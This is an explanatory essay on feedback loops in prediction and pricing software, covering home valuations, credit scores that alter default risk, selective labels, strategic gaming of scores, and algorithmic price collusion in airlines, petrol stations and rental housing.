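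Zestimates could also affect property tax valuations. US tax assessors must value every home using sales of only some, as *Fair Property Tax* (2026) explains, and many use machine learning to do it. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines data from Cook County, Illinois, whose assessor trains its own model on past sales. If Zestimates influence those sale prices, their errors can enter the tax valuations even though the assessor never uses a Zestimate. Zillow has also used property taxes as one source for its Zestimates, so a tax valuation that agrees with a Zestimate may not be independent evidence that either is right.

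## Credit scores that change the chance of default

Unlike a website that publishes home valuations, a lender acts directly on its own forecast. A credit score ranks people by their risk of default, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Three different feedback loops can follow, and people often confuse them:

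- **The score changes the loan.** A low score brings a higher interest rate or a refusal, which can itself change the borrower's chance of default.
- **The score changes what the lender learns.** A lender sees repayment only for the people it accepts, so its next model learns from a sample that its last model chose.
- **The score changes the borrower.** People alter their behaviour or their records to get a better score.

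A lender can have one of these problems without the others. If it refuses someone who then borrows elsewhere on the same terms, it loses information about that person but does not change their chance of default.

### What happens when a score falls by chance

Most people with low scores would be riskier borrowers anyway, so to measure a score's own effect, researchers need scores that change for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

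Under Peruvian banking rules, a change in the exchange rate can lower a borrower's credit rating. Each bank rates its borrowers from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss). If a bank that holds at least 20% of a person's debt gives a bad rating, the person's other banks must match it. Many Peruvians borrow in both soles and US dollars. Suppose someone owes one bank the equivalent of 190 soles on a badly rated dollar loan and owes another bank 810 soles on a sound loan, so the bad loan is 19% of the total. If the dollar rises by 10%, the bad loan grows to 209 soles out of 1,019, or 20.5%, and the second bank must downgrade the borrower.

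Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, compared borrowers pushed by exchange rates just above the 20% threshold for a downgrade with borrowers just below it. The downgrade was statistically detectable for no more than five months, but the downgraded borrowers received less new credit over the next three years. They were also more likely to leave the consumer loan market, although they had paid down their worst loans. The banks had enough information to see that the exchange rate had caused the downgrade, but they still lent less. These results concern access to credit, which is only part of the loop.

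Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured how a lower credit score affects default. The scoring rule they studied counts several lender checks of a person's credit report within 14 days as one. A check just after the cut-off counts separately and lowers the score by five points on average. The lower score had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with past derogatory marks, such as missed payments.

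That is a large response to a five-point drop. If every further point had the same effect, a 50-point drop would add 32 percentage points to the default rate, which is hard to believe. Small drops may matter mainly when they take someone below a lender's cut-off. Duarte and Fonseca also estimate, more cautiously, that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with past marks. A default forecast that is 10 percentage points higher would then raise the actual risk by at least 1.3 percentage points, so the response slope b is at least 0.13.

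Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit these self-fulfilling defaults, while one aiming to separate defaulters from other borrowers would not. Lenders commonly judge scores by how well they separate the two. Suppose 20% of people with past marks default, compared with 5% of people with clean records, and the score's own effect raises the 20% to 23.2%. Even if the company forecasts the new rate correctly, its average squared error for people with past marks rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.232 × 0.768 = 0.178, because outcomes are harder to predict as the rate gets closer to 50%. But the gap between the two groups widens from 15 to 18.2 percentage points, so the score separates defaulters from other borrowers better.

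The largest estimate comes from an online lending marketplace. In March 2020, a regulatory change shifted some borrowers' FICO scores, the most widely used credit scores in the United States, without a matching change in their risk. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth of the University of Michigan used this change to compare default among borrowers with similar risk but different scores. A score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76%, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. That reduction would lower a 10% default rate to 2.4%.

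A standard deviation is a much bigger change than five points, so this result does not contradict Duarte and Fonseca's. But during the year after March 2020, the US government paused payments on federal student loans, which left many borrowers with more cash as well as better credit records. If the people whose scores rose also had more cash, the 76% would include the effects of both the higher scores and the extra cash.

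A higher score can also make default more likely. Chava, Paradkar and Zhang studied people who took out loans from online marketplaces, often to pay off credit cards. The borrowers' scores rose by 14 to 21 points, and their card limits then increased. Within a year their card balances had returned to the old level, and they had the new loan as well. Over two years their likelihood of default was 65% to 96% higher. The new loan probably caused some of this increase, so the figure does not measure the effect of the score alone. But the study shows how a forecast of low risk can be self-negating if lenders respond by lending people more than they can repay.

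Existing car loans are a poor place to look for a self-fulfilling effect, because a lower score rarely changes the terms of a loan that someone already has. Millions of borrowers' scores fell when late student loan payments began to count against them again after the pause. Kelley Blue Book's *End of Student Debt Relief Will Change Car Loans* describes a FICO analysis that found most of these borrowers kept paying their car loans, which is only weak evidence against the effect.

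### Separating the interest rate from the borrower

In the usual account of the loop, a higher interest rate makes the loan harder to repay. That could explain why borrowers with expensive loans default more often, but high rates may also drive away careful borrowers who can find cheaper loans. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

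Researchers worked with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% annual interest. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate, and 4,348 of them borrowed. After clients had accepted, the lender surprised some of them with a lower rate. It also promised some clients the same low rate on future loans for a year if they kept up their payments.

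Suppose some clients accept an offer of 11% a month and others accept 7%. Three comparisons are then possible:

- Of the clients who accepted 11%, some actually pay 7%. Both groups agreed to the same offer, so any difference in default comes from the rate they pay.
- Of the clients who pay 7%, some had been willing to pay 11%. The rate is now the same, so any difference comes from the kind of person each offer attracted.
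- Of the clients with the same offer and the same rate, some also have the promise of cheap future loans. Any difference comes from that promise.

The interest rate that clients paid had only a weak effect on repayment. On one measure, cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the number of months in arrears by about 3%, a marginally significant result. Higher offered rates seemed to attract slightly riskier clients, but the difference was never statistically significant. Promising clients cheap future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, and larger discounts reduced it more.

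So whether clients repaid depended more on what they stood to lose than on the cost of the current loan. A low score could likewise raise default, because people who expect poor terms even if they repay have less reason to do so. But the experiment only lowered rates, and most of the loans lasted four months, so it does not show how a sharp rate increase would affect a new borrower with a five-year loan.

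Rigbi (2008), in *The Effects of Usury Laws*, studied an increase in the maximum interest rate allowed on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. Legal caps had ranged from 6% to 36% depending on the borrower's state, until a change in how Prosper issued its loans suddenly raised the cap to 36% in all but one state. Default did not rise, which also suggests that the interest rate alone has a modest effect, although a higher cap makes no difference to borrowers who were already paying less than the old cap.

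### Two accurate ratings for one company

If borrowers respond strongly enough, more than one forecast can be correct. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a company that must pay more interest when its credit rating falls. Such terms are common. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms said their financial contracts contained explicit rating triggers.

Suppose a company with a good rating pays $5 million a year in interest and has a 2% chance of default. With a poor rating it pays $9 million, its owners are quicker to let it default, and the chance of default is 20%. If "good" means a risk below 10%, both ratings are accurate, and an agency that compared either one with later defaults would find nothing wrong.

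Manso calls the two outcomes the soft-rating-agency and tough-rating-agency equilibria. Each is stable because the agency has no reason to revise its rating. In Manso's main numerical example, losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the value of the company's assets in the tough one.

In the model, competition between rating agencies can do harm, because if a company's interest rate depends on the lowest rating that any agency gives it, only the equilibrium with the most defaults survives. A small fee from the rated company can help by giving the agency a stake in the company's survival, although such fees are widely criticised for encouraging generous ratings. A little bad news can also push a company from the soft equilibrium towards the tough one, causing a downgrade of several levels at once.

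These results apply less well to consumers. In the model, the company's owners choose the most profitable moment to default, and a downgrade raises the interest on the company's existing debt. Most people default because they cannot pay, and many have fixed-rate loans.

### Learning only from accepted borrowers

A label is an outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which outcomes could be observed. A lender's records, for example, show repayment or default only for applicants who received loans.

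Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same income and job but different bank balances. Loan officers looked at the balances, but the lender's new model does not use them.

| Bank balance | Applicants | Approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 600 | 540 | 5% |
| Low | 400 | 40 | 30% |

The lender's records contain 27 defaults among people with healthy balances and 12 among people with low ones, for a total of 39 out of 580, or 6.7%. A model trained on these records forecasts a 6.7% risk for all 1,000 applicants, although their true average is 15%. If the lender accepts everyone with a forecast below 10%, it will have more than twice as many defaults as it expects. This happens because the records left out most of the risky applicants, not because the loans made anyone riskier.

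One correction is to reweight the records. The lender approved nine in ten people with healthy balances, so each approved person in that group counts as 10/9 of a person. It approved one in ten people with low balances, so each approved person in that group counts as ten. The weighted number of defaults is 27 × 10/9 + 12 × 10 = 150, which gives the correct rate of 15%. This works only if the lender saved the balances and approved at least some people with low ones. The estimate can also be imprecise. If 8 of the 40 approved people with low balances had happened to default instead of 12, it would be 11%.

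A method named after the economist James Heckman can help when the lender did not save the information. It requires something that affected approval but not repayment, such as how much money the lender had available. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants in a tight month and 5% of them default. In an easier month it approves 60% of similar applicants and 7% default. Defaults rise from 2.5 to 4.2 per 100 applicants, so the ten extra people approved account for 1.7 defaults, a rate of 17%. To estimate the risk of the remaining 40, the method has to assume how the pattern continues.

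A lender can also check how rejected applicants repaid other debts. For example, someone who was refused a mortgage may have a car loan. But people may treat the two debts differently, and the refusal may have changed their finances. Approving a few rejected applicants at random avoids both problems but leads to some extra defaults.

Without a correction, a lender's overestimates of a group's risk tend to last longer than its underestimates. If a lender underestimates the risk, it makes loans, sees the defaults and learns. But if it rejects everyone above a 10% risk and estimates a group's risk at 15% when the true figure is 5%, it makes no loans to that group and never sees evidence of its mistake.

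Repayment outcomes can be missing for most loan requests. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 231,144 requests made on Prosper in 2007 and 2008. Lenders funded only 8.4% of them, and 35.3% of the funded loans defaulted. Without assumptions about the unfunded requests, the default rate across all requests, had lenders funded them all, could be anywhere from 3% to 95%. The paper applies a version of Heckman's correction, but nobody can check its forecasts for loans that were never made, so the size of the error from selective labels on Prosper remains unknown.

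### Borrowers who adapt to the score

Strategic classification is the problem of making decisions about people who can change their data in response. In credit scoring, the lender chooses a scoring rule, then each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the effort and money it takes to get one. Most research on the problem assumes that these changes do not affect repayment.

Perdomo and colleagues used this idea to test their retraining theorem on a public dataset of borrowers. Their simulated applicants could change some inputs, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Let x be an applicant's true number of credit lines, x′ the number they show the lender, and θ the amount that each line adds to their risk score. The applicant chooses x′ to make

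θx′ + (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

as small as possible. The first term is the effect on the risk score and the second is the cost of the change. The solution is x′ = x − εθ. If θ is 0.5 and ε is 2, for example, everyone closes one credit line. A larger ε means that changes are cheaper, so the data respond more to the model.

When borrowers reacted weakly to the model (small ε), retraining settled within a few rounds. When they reacted strongly (large ε), each new model moved further from the last. The simulation shows that retraining can fail on realistic credit data, but because a formula generated the borrowers' reactions, it does not show that real applicants react strongly enough to cause this failure.

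The formula also makes gaming less harmful than it might be, because every applicant changes by the same amount, so they all look safer but stay in the same order. In practice, some people can change their records more easily than others, so a risky applicant who can may be ranked above a safe one who cannot.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how hard it is for people to change their phone habits in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders predict repayment from phone records. The researchers built an app that collected similar records, then paid people to change particular habits, such as making more calls. Participants found it easier to change outgoing communication than incoming, and texts than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of their calls varied, were harder to change than simple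 averages.

The researchers used these costs to train a model that relies less on habits that are easy to fake. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the scoring worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, while that of the new model fell by about 8%. The experiment measured gaming directly, with real money at stake, but the app made no loans, so the results do not show how much a lender would lose.

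Some attempts to improve a score involve real changes in behaviour. In an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, described in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman found that telling people they could see their FICO score reduced late payments and raised their scores. The higher scores were justified because these borrowers had become more reliable, at least for a time.

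Credit-builder loans are a harder case, because people take them specifically to improve their scores. The lender typically keeps the money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments, then releases it at the end. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, randomly encouraged some people to take out a credit-builder loan. On average, the loans had no effect on people's scores or on whether they had a score, but people without other loans did better and people who already had loans did worse. Burke and colleagues explain in an earlier summary that the extra payment caused many people to fall behind on their existing debts.

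The loans did not make credit scores less accurate. People who are short of money find it hard to make payments every month, so whether borrowers managed it gave lenders useful information. A signal that is hard to fake can stay informative even when everyone knows that it counts.

Prosper's borrowers used to explain in their own words why they needed a loan, and investors could learn something from how they wrote. Such writing is now much easier to fake. Cong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the old descriptions, then simulated lenders' decisions, assuming that the rewriting did not change who repaid. The table shows the results for lenders with a powerful model and the returns of simulated lenders who imitated Prosper's actual investors.

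| Scenario | Wrong approvals, powerful model | Return, powerful model | Return, imitating past investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 6.8% | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| Rewritten, lenders do not adapt | 15.1% | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Rewritten, lenders retrain | 12.2% | 20.6% | 2.1% |

If lenders did not adapt, the descriptions became almost worthless, since a model that ignored them earned 14.4%. Rewriting made the descriptions more alike, so they revealed less about the borrower. Lenders with a powerful model recovered much of the lost return by retraining it. Cong and colleagues attribute this recovery to greater reliance on facts such as credit history. Retraining did not help lenders who imitated past investors.

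Almost every borrower in the simulation had a better chance of funding if they used ChatGPT, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The real effect in consumer lending today is probably smaller, since many lenders do not ask for such descriptions and Prosper has stopped using them.

### From one borrower to a whole credit market

A single lender's mistake usually has a limited effect because the applicant can go to another lender, but the effect is larger when lenders share the same forecast. A guide from the credit union SCCU repeats FICO's claim that its scores are used in more than 90% of US lending decisions. Lenders combine the scores with their own information, so they do not all reach the same decision, but a wrong score can affect a person's applications to many lenders.

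Many scores must also change in the same direction at about the same time. The pause on student loan payments raised many scores at about the same time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the median score of student loan borrowers rose by 11 points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020. The government also erased the records of past student loan defaults. *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that erasing these records raised the borrowers' scores almost automatically and gave them more access to other credit.

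The response slope, b, roughly indicates how far such a change could spread. Suppose a recession raises the default risk of people with past derogatory marks by 10 percentage points, and lenders lower their scores to match. If b is 0.13, the lower scores add another 1.3 points of risk, which lowers the scores again and adds 0.17, and so on. The total increase is 10/(1 − 0.13), or about 11.5 points. If b were 0.5, the total would be 20 points.

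Duarte and Fonseca's figure of 0.13 is a minimum, and it applies only to people with past marks. They found no effect for people with clean records, which lowers the average for the whole market. But studies of individual borrowers also miss effects that a five-point drop in one person's score doesn't cause. When many people lose credit together, they spend less, so businesses cut jobs and other borrowers fall behind. Lenders that lose money may then tighten their rules for everyone.

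Evidence from whole markets is harder to interpret. *How Does Online Lending Influence Bankruptcy Filings?* (Wang and Overby, 2021) reports that bankruptcies increased in states that approved the online lender Lending Club. This suggests that wider access to credit can increase defaults across a state, but it does not separate the effect of Lending Club's risk forecasts from the effect of having another lender.

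Garmaise and Natividad estimate that, for people whom every lender had put in the worst category, the bad rating alone accounted for 25% to 65% of the later fall in borrowing. If the same is true of many borrowers after a recession, credit records could slow the recovery. They suggest that governments consider adjusting how long bad records stay on file to the state of the economy. However, erasing records would also weaken people's incentive to repay. *Asymmetric Information, Reputation, and Welfare in Online Credit Markets* (Xin, 2023) models online lending and finds that removing borrowers' reputations leads to much more default and less money from lenders.

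## Pricing software that learns from demand it has shaped

A shop's records show how many people bought at the prices it charged but not what those people would have done at other prices, much as a lender's records leave out the applicants it rejected. Pricing software that learns from such records can gradually lower a company's revenue. If several competitors use it, it can also raise their prices without any agreement between them.

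### How an airline can shrink its own full-fare sales

Airlines sell identical seats at several fares, and their software decides how many seats to reserve for customers who will pay more. A standard method, Littlewood's rule, compares the cheap fare with the full fare multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at full fare. If the cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, the airline reserves a seat only when the chance of selling it at full fare is at least 70%. Airlines estimate that chance from past full-fare sales.

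Many passengers would pay the full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can. The rule assumes instead that the number of full-fare customers doesn't depend on how many cheap seats are available. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how this mistake can make full-fare sales, the number of seats reserved for full-fare customers, and revenue fall from one flight to the next.

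Suppose a flight has 100 seats, a full fare of $300 and a cheap fare of $150. Eight customers need a full-fare ticket because they may have to change their plans. Another 100 want the cheap fare, and 80 of them would pay the full fare if the cheap seats were sold out. These 100 customers book in random order, so four in five cheap seats go to someone who would have paid $300. The airline uses a simple version of the rule and reserves as many seats for full-fare customers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight.

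| Flight | Seats reserved | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 | $25,500 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 72 | $24,600 |
| 3 | 72 | 28 | 66 | $24,000 |
| 4 | 66 | 34 | 61 | $23,400 |
| 5 | 61 | 39 | 57 | $22,950 |
| Long run | 40 | 60 | 40 | $21,000 |

On the first flight, 80 customers would pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can, and eight of them get one of the ten cheap tickets. The other 72 pay full fare, as do eight customers who need a full-fare ticket. Because the airline sold 80 full-fare tickets, it reserves 80 seats for full-fare customers on the next flight. That leaves more cheap seats, which draw away more customers who would have paid full fare.

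Each seat removed from the reservation lowers full-fare sales by 0.8, so the response slope b is 0.8. Because b is below 1, the reservations settle, in this case at 40 seats. The airline then sells exactly 40 full-fare tickets, so its forecast looks perfect. But this stable point is far from the optimum, since the airline would earn $26,400 if it sold no cheap tickets. Its records contain no sign of a mistake. The airline could discover the problem by reserving 90 seats on some flights and 60 on others, which would produce 80 and 56 full-fare sales.

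An earlier summary of the work (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes a case with random demand. A plane has 100 seats, and the cheap fare is 70% of the full fare. Three groups of about 50 customers each book in turn: bargain hunters, flexible customers, and customers who buy only full-fare tickets. The best policy is to reserve 95 seats for full-fare sales. An airline that overlooks the flexible customers, and assumes there are 75 of each other kind, would reserve 70. If it never updated its model, it would stay at 70 and lose some revenue. In all ten simulated runs where the airline learned from its sales, the number of reserved seats fell from 100 towards zero, the worst possible value.

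That slide is also partly due to missing data. An airline that records only ticket sales doesn't count the full-fare customers it turned away after the plane filled up. Airlines have methods to correct for this, but Kleywegt and colleagues show that even a complete count of would-be full-fare buyers depends on how many seats the airline reserves for them, because the count leaves out flexible customers who have already bought cheap tickets.

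These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show how much real airlines lose. Some people in the industry knew of the effect before the proofs appeared.

### How a missing rival distorts a demand curve

A seller can make a similar mistake about its competitors. Suppose two shops sell similar downloads that cost nothing to supply, and each shop's daily sales follow this rule:

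customers = 48 − 9 × own price + 6 × rival's price.

This is a rescaled version of the demand equation in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021). In the competitive outcome, where each shop chooses its best price given the other's, each charges $4, serves 36 customers and earns $144. If they acted as one company, each would charge $8, serve 24 customers and earn $192.

Now suppose each shop's software ignores the rival and fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. If the two shops' prices have varied independently, the software correctly estimates that a $1 increase loses nine customers. But if their prices have always risen and fallen together, each $1 increase came with a $1 increase by the rival, which brought back six of the nine customers, so the software estimates a loss of only three. It fits the line 48 − 3 × price, and the best price on that line is $8.

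At $8, either shop could earn more by undercutting the other. A price of $5.33 would attract 48 customers and bring in $256. The software predicts only 32 customers and about $171, so it keeps the price at $8. The price stays high because the software underestimates how many customers a lower price would attract, not because either shop fears retaliation.

Most cases lie between these two. Let r be the average change in the rival's price when a shop's own price rises by $1. If r is the same for both shops and their prices settle, the price is

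48 / (12 − 6r).

The resulting price is $4 when r is 0, $5.33 when r is 0.5 and $8 when r is 1. When r is −0.5, meaning the prices tend to move in opposite directions, the price is $3.20, below the competitive level. Ignoring a rival can therefore help customers as well as harm them.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, proved that the prices sellers reach depend on what they already know about demand. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) summarise the three cases in an online appendix. If sellers know how many customers they lose by raising prices and have to learn only the overall level of demand, prices reach the competitive level. If they know the overall level but have to learn how customers respond to price, prices reach the joint monopoly level. If they have to learn both, prices can settle almost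 anywhere, depending on where they started.

The example illustrates the second case. At $4, a shop has 36 customers. If its software assumes there would be 48 at a price of zero, it calculates that the shop loses three customers for each dollar it charges. The software then raises the price to $8, and the shop serves 24 customers, which is again a loss of three per dollar, so the new data appear to confirm the error.

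### Whether prices would move together by themselves

Hansen and colleagues asked whether independent software could produce this kind of correlation. Each simulated seller used a bandit algorithm that scores each price by adding the average profit earned at that price so far to a bonus, which is larger for prices the seller has rarely tried. The seller then charges the price with the highest score. In the simplest version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price.

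Random demand gives the sellers different experiences, so they try different prices at different times. Without randomness, two identical algorithms soon have the same scores and make the same choices. Hansen and colleagues proved that, with two possible prices and no randomness, the sellers charge the same price as each other in every period from the third onwards. They end up charging the high price almost all the time.

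They then ran simulations with 91 possible prices and two million periods. On the scale of the example above, the median long-run price was about $4.70 when demand was noisiest and $7.50 when it was clearest. The two sellers' prices were nearly identical in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the clearest. With a different algorithm, which chose a price completely at random 1% of the time, prices stayed close to $4 at every noise level. The risk of high prices therefore depends on how sellers experiment as well as on what their models omit.

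Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the prices of 830 best-selling products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. For products with the steadiest demand, the two top-ranked sellers' prices were more closely correlated with each other and higher relative to other sellers' prices. Both results fit the theory. But they had to use the flow of customer reviews to estimate how steady demand was, and they could not see the sellers' costs or software. Sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may change their prices together simply because their costs change together.

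Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are more sceptical that high prices would last. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who ignore their rivals' prices, with "informed" sellers, who take them into account. If all sellers are oblivious and experiment less over time, prices can settle at many levels. In simulations where two sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller kept experimenting more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

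The seller who experiments more also learns to respond better to its rival. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the others, until all of them vary their prices permanently. This random variation breaks the correlation, and prices reach the competitive level. But sellers lose money because they rarely charge their best price. In the two-shop example, random changes of around 50 cents would cost each shop 9 × 0.5² = $2.25 a day out of $144.

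Informed sellers reach the competitive price without this permanent cost, and they earn more than oblivious sellers in the same market. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does best by including rivals' prices, and they call high prices among oblivious sellers "failures to learn". This is a strong argument against choosing to ignore rivals in the hope of higher prices, but a weaker argument that companies already earning high profits would change their software, because a shop that earns $192 and sees accurate sales forecasts has little reason to suspect a problem.

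### Software that learns to punish price cuts

Prices can also stay high because software has learned that price cuts don't pay. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that observe each other's prices and use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the seller updates one entry:

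new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profits count. The sellers first choose prices at random, then rely increasingly on the table.

Calvano and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers obtained, with 0% meaning competitive profits and 100% meaning monopoly profits. Two sellers typically obtained 70% to 90%, depending on the settings. In the main experiment, two sellers obtained 85%, three obtained 64% and four obtained 56%. In the two-shop example, 85% would mean earning about $185 instead of $144.

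To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut left the first seller worse off in more than 95% of cases. Nearly all the extra profit disappeared when the sellers had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits.

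Learned punishment differs from a misread demand curve in whether a price cut would be profitable. A Q-learning seller that cuts its price loses money because its rival retaliates. In the two-shop example, a shop would gain by cutting its price, but its software doesn't show this.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise when one seller uses a standard no-regret algorithm, which makes no threats, and a second seller sets its prices to earn the most against that algorithm.

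The main objection to the Q-learning result is that the sellers learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be 24 years if each period lasted 15 minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their software in simulations before using it. But training with one partner transfers poorly to another. When trained sellers switched partners, the gain from collusion fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

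*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, adds that the simulated competitors all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Real companies would probably need an explicit agreement to match each other so closely. The critique also finds that another pricing rule outperforms Q-learning, so a company using Q-learning would have reason to switch. It concludes that competition authorities don't yet have grounds to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms in general, and should worry more about software that companies use to carry out a cartel agreement.

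Random changes in the market weakened collusion in Calvano and colleagues' tests but did not end it. The gain was still 70% when demand swung widely, and just under 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. The objection about training time also applies less to language models (covered in a later section), which can set prices without learning from scratch.

### Petrol stations in Germany

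The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became common, which supports the method.

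Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because local competition is about to ease, in which case its margins would rise even without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters as an instrument. If a brand adopts the software across the country, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to use it for reasons unrelated to that town. The method would fail if the brand simultaneously made other changes that raised margins.

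Adopting pricing software raised margins, but only at gas stations with local competitors. In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues report that in towns with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In their first version, from August 2020, they estimated an average increase of 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted.

This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. Software that only predicted demand more accurately should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose rival had not adopted it. The results therefore suggest that the software weakened competition.

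They don't show how it did so. The same pattern could arise if the two stations ignored each other but their prices moved together, or if both had learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss a third possibility, in which competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. Distinguishing these explanations would require access to the software, or an experiment that changed one station's price and recorded the other's response.

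### Rent-setting software in the United States

Many American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. The largest supplier is RealPage, which bought a major competitor's product in 2017. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put RealPage's share of the market for such software above 80%. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that RealPage's algorithms price nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings.

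The software could raise rents without reducing competition, by forecasting demand better so that landlords stop charging too little when demand is strong. It could also raise them by leading competing landlords to set rents as if they belonged to one company, which would reduce competition.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate better forecasting from coordination, using building-level rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and hand-collected records of which management companies used the software. Landlords with the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries than those without it, as one would expect from better forecasting. An earlier version of the paper also found higher rents and lower occupancy during recoveries in cities where more landlords used the software. Coordination could produce that result,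 but so could landlords correctly holding out for better-paying tenants.

Their second test estimates how renters choose between buildings, then checks which kind of landlord behaviour best explains the rents. In the example of the two shops, an analyst might know the demand equation and see both shops charging $8, but not know their costs. If the shops compete, $8 is the best price for each only if a download costs $5.33 to supply, while if they coordinate, $8 is the best price if a download costs nothing. The analyst can then judge which cost is more plausible, and check whether the implied costs change when they shouldn't, such as when a nearby competitor adopts the same software.

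Calder-Wang and Kim found that coordination among users of the same software explained rents better than independent competition did. They estimate that this coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. The figure depends on their model of demand. If renters are less willing to move than the model assumes, for instance, some ordinary market power will look like coordination.

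Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer a different interpretation. According to a summary by Managerial Econ (2026), their model predicts that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, because each can respond to actual vacancies instead of the average. It also predicts that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, since a full building can't take tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. In an article on PYMNTS, the three argue that this explains why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is so small. Their argument doesn't rule out coordination, because landlords could still coordinate for a small gain.

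Data sharing might also change rents without collusion, because each landlord can make a better-informed choice. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion.

Shared software could also make landlords misread demand. If it recommends increases to many buildings at once, each building loses fewer tenants than it would by raising its rent alone. A model fitted separately to each building's records would then estimate that tenants barely respond to rent, and would recommend further increases. This is the two-shop error with r close to 1. None of these studies tests for it, and a test for coordination might not distinguish this error from coordination, because both lead to rents close to those a single owner would choose.

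### Which of these mechanisms the law reaches

American antitrust law treats some agreements, such as ordinary price-fixing, as illegal in themselves under the per se rule. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court hearing tenants' claims against RealPage chose the rule of reason, so the tenants have to prove much more than they would under the per se rule. The court noted that the landlords had started using the software at different times, did not communicate directly, did not always follow the software's recommendations and had no way to enforce them.

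McQuade (2025) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that existing law does not adequately address the RealPage scheme and that new laws should target its essential features without burdening harmless ones.

In October 2025, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims. The US Justice Department, which had sued RealPage in August 2024, proposed a settlement with the company in November 2025. It would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old.

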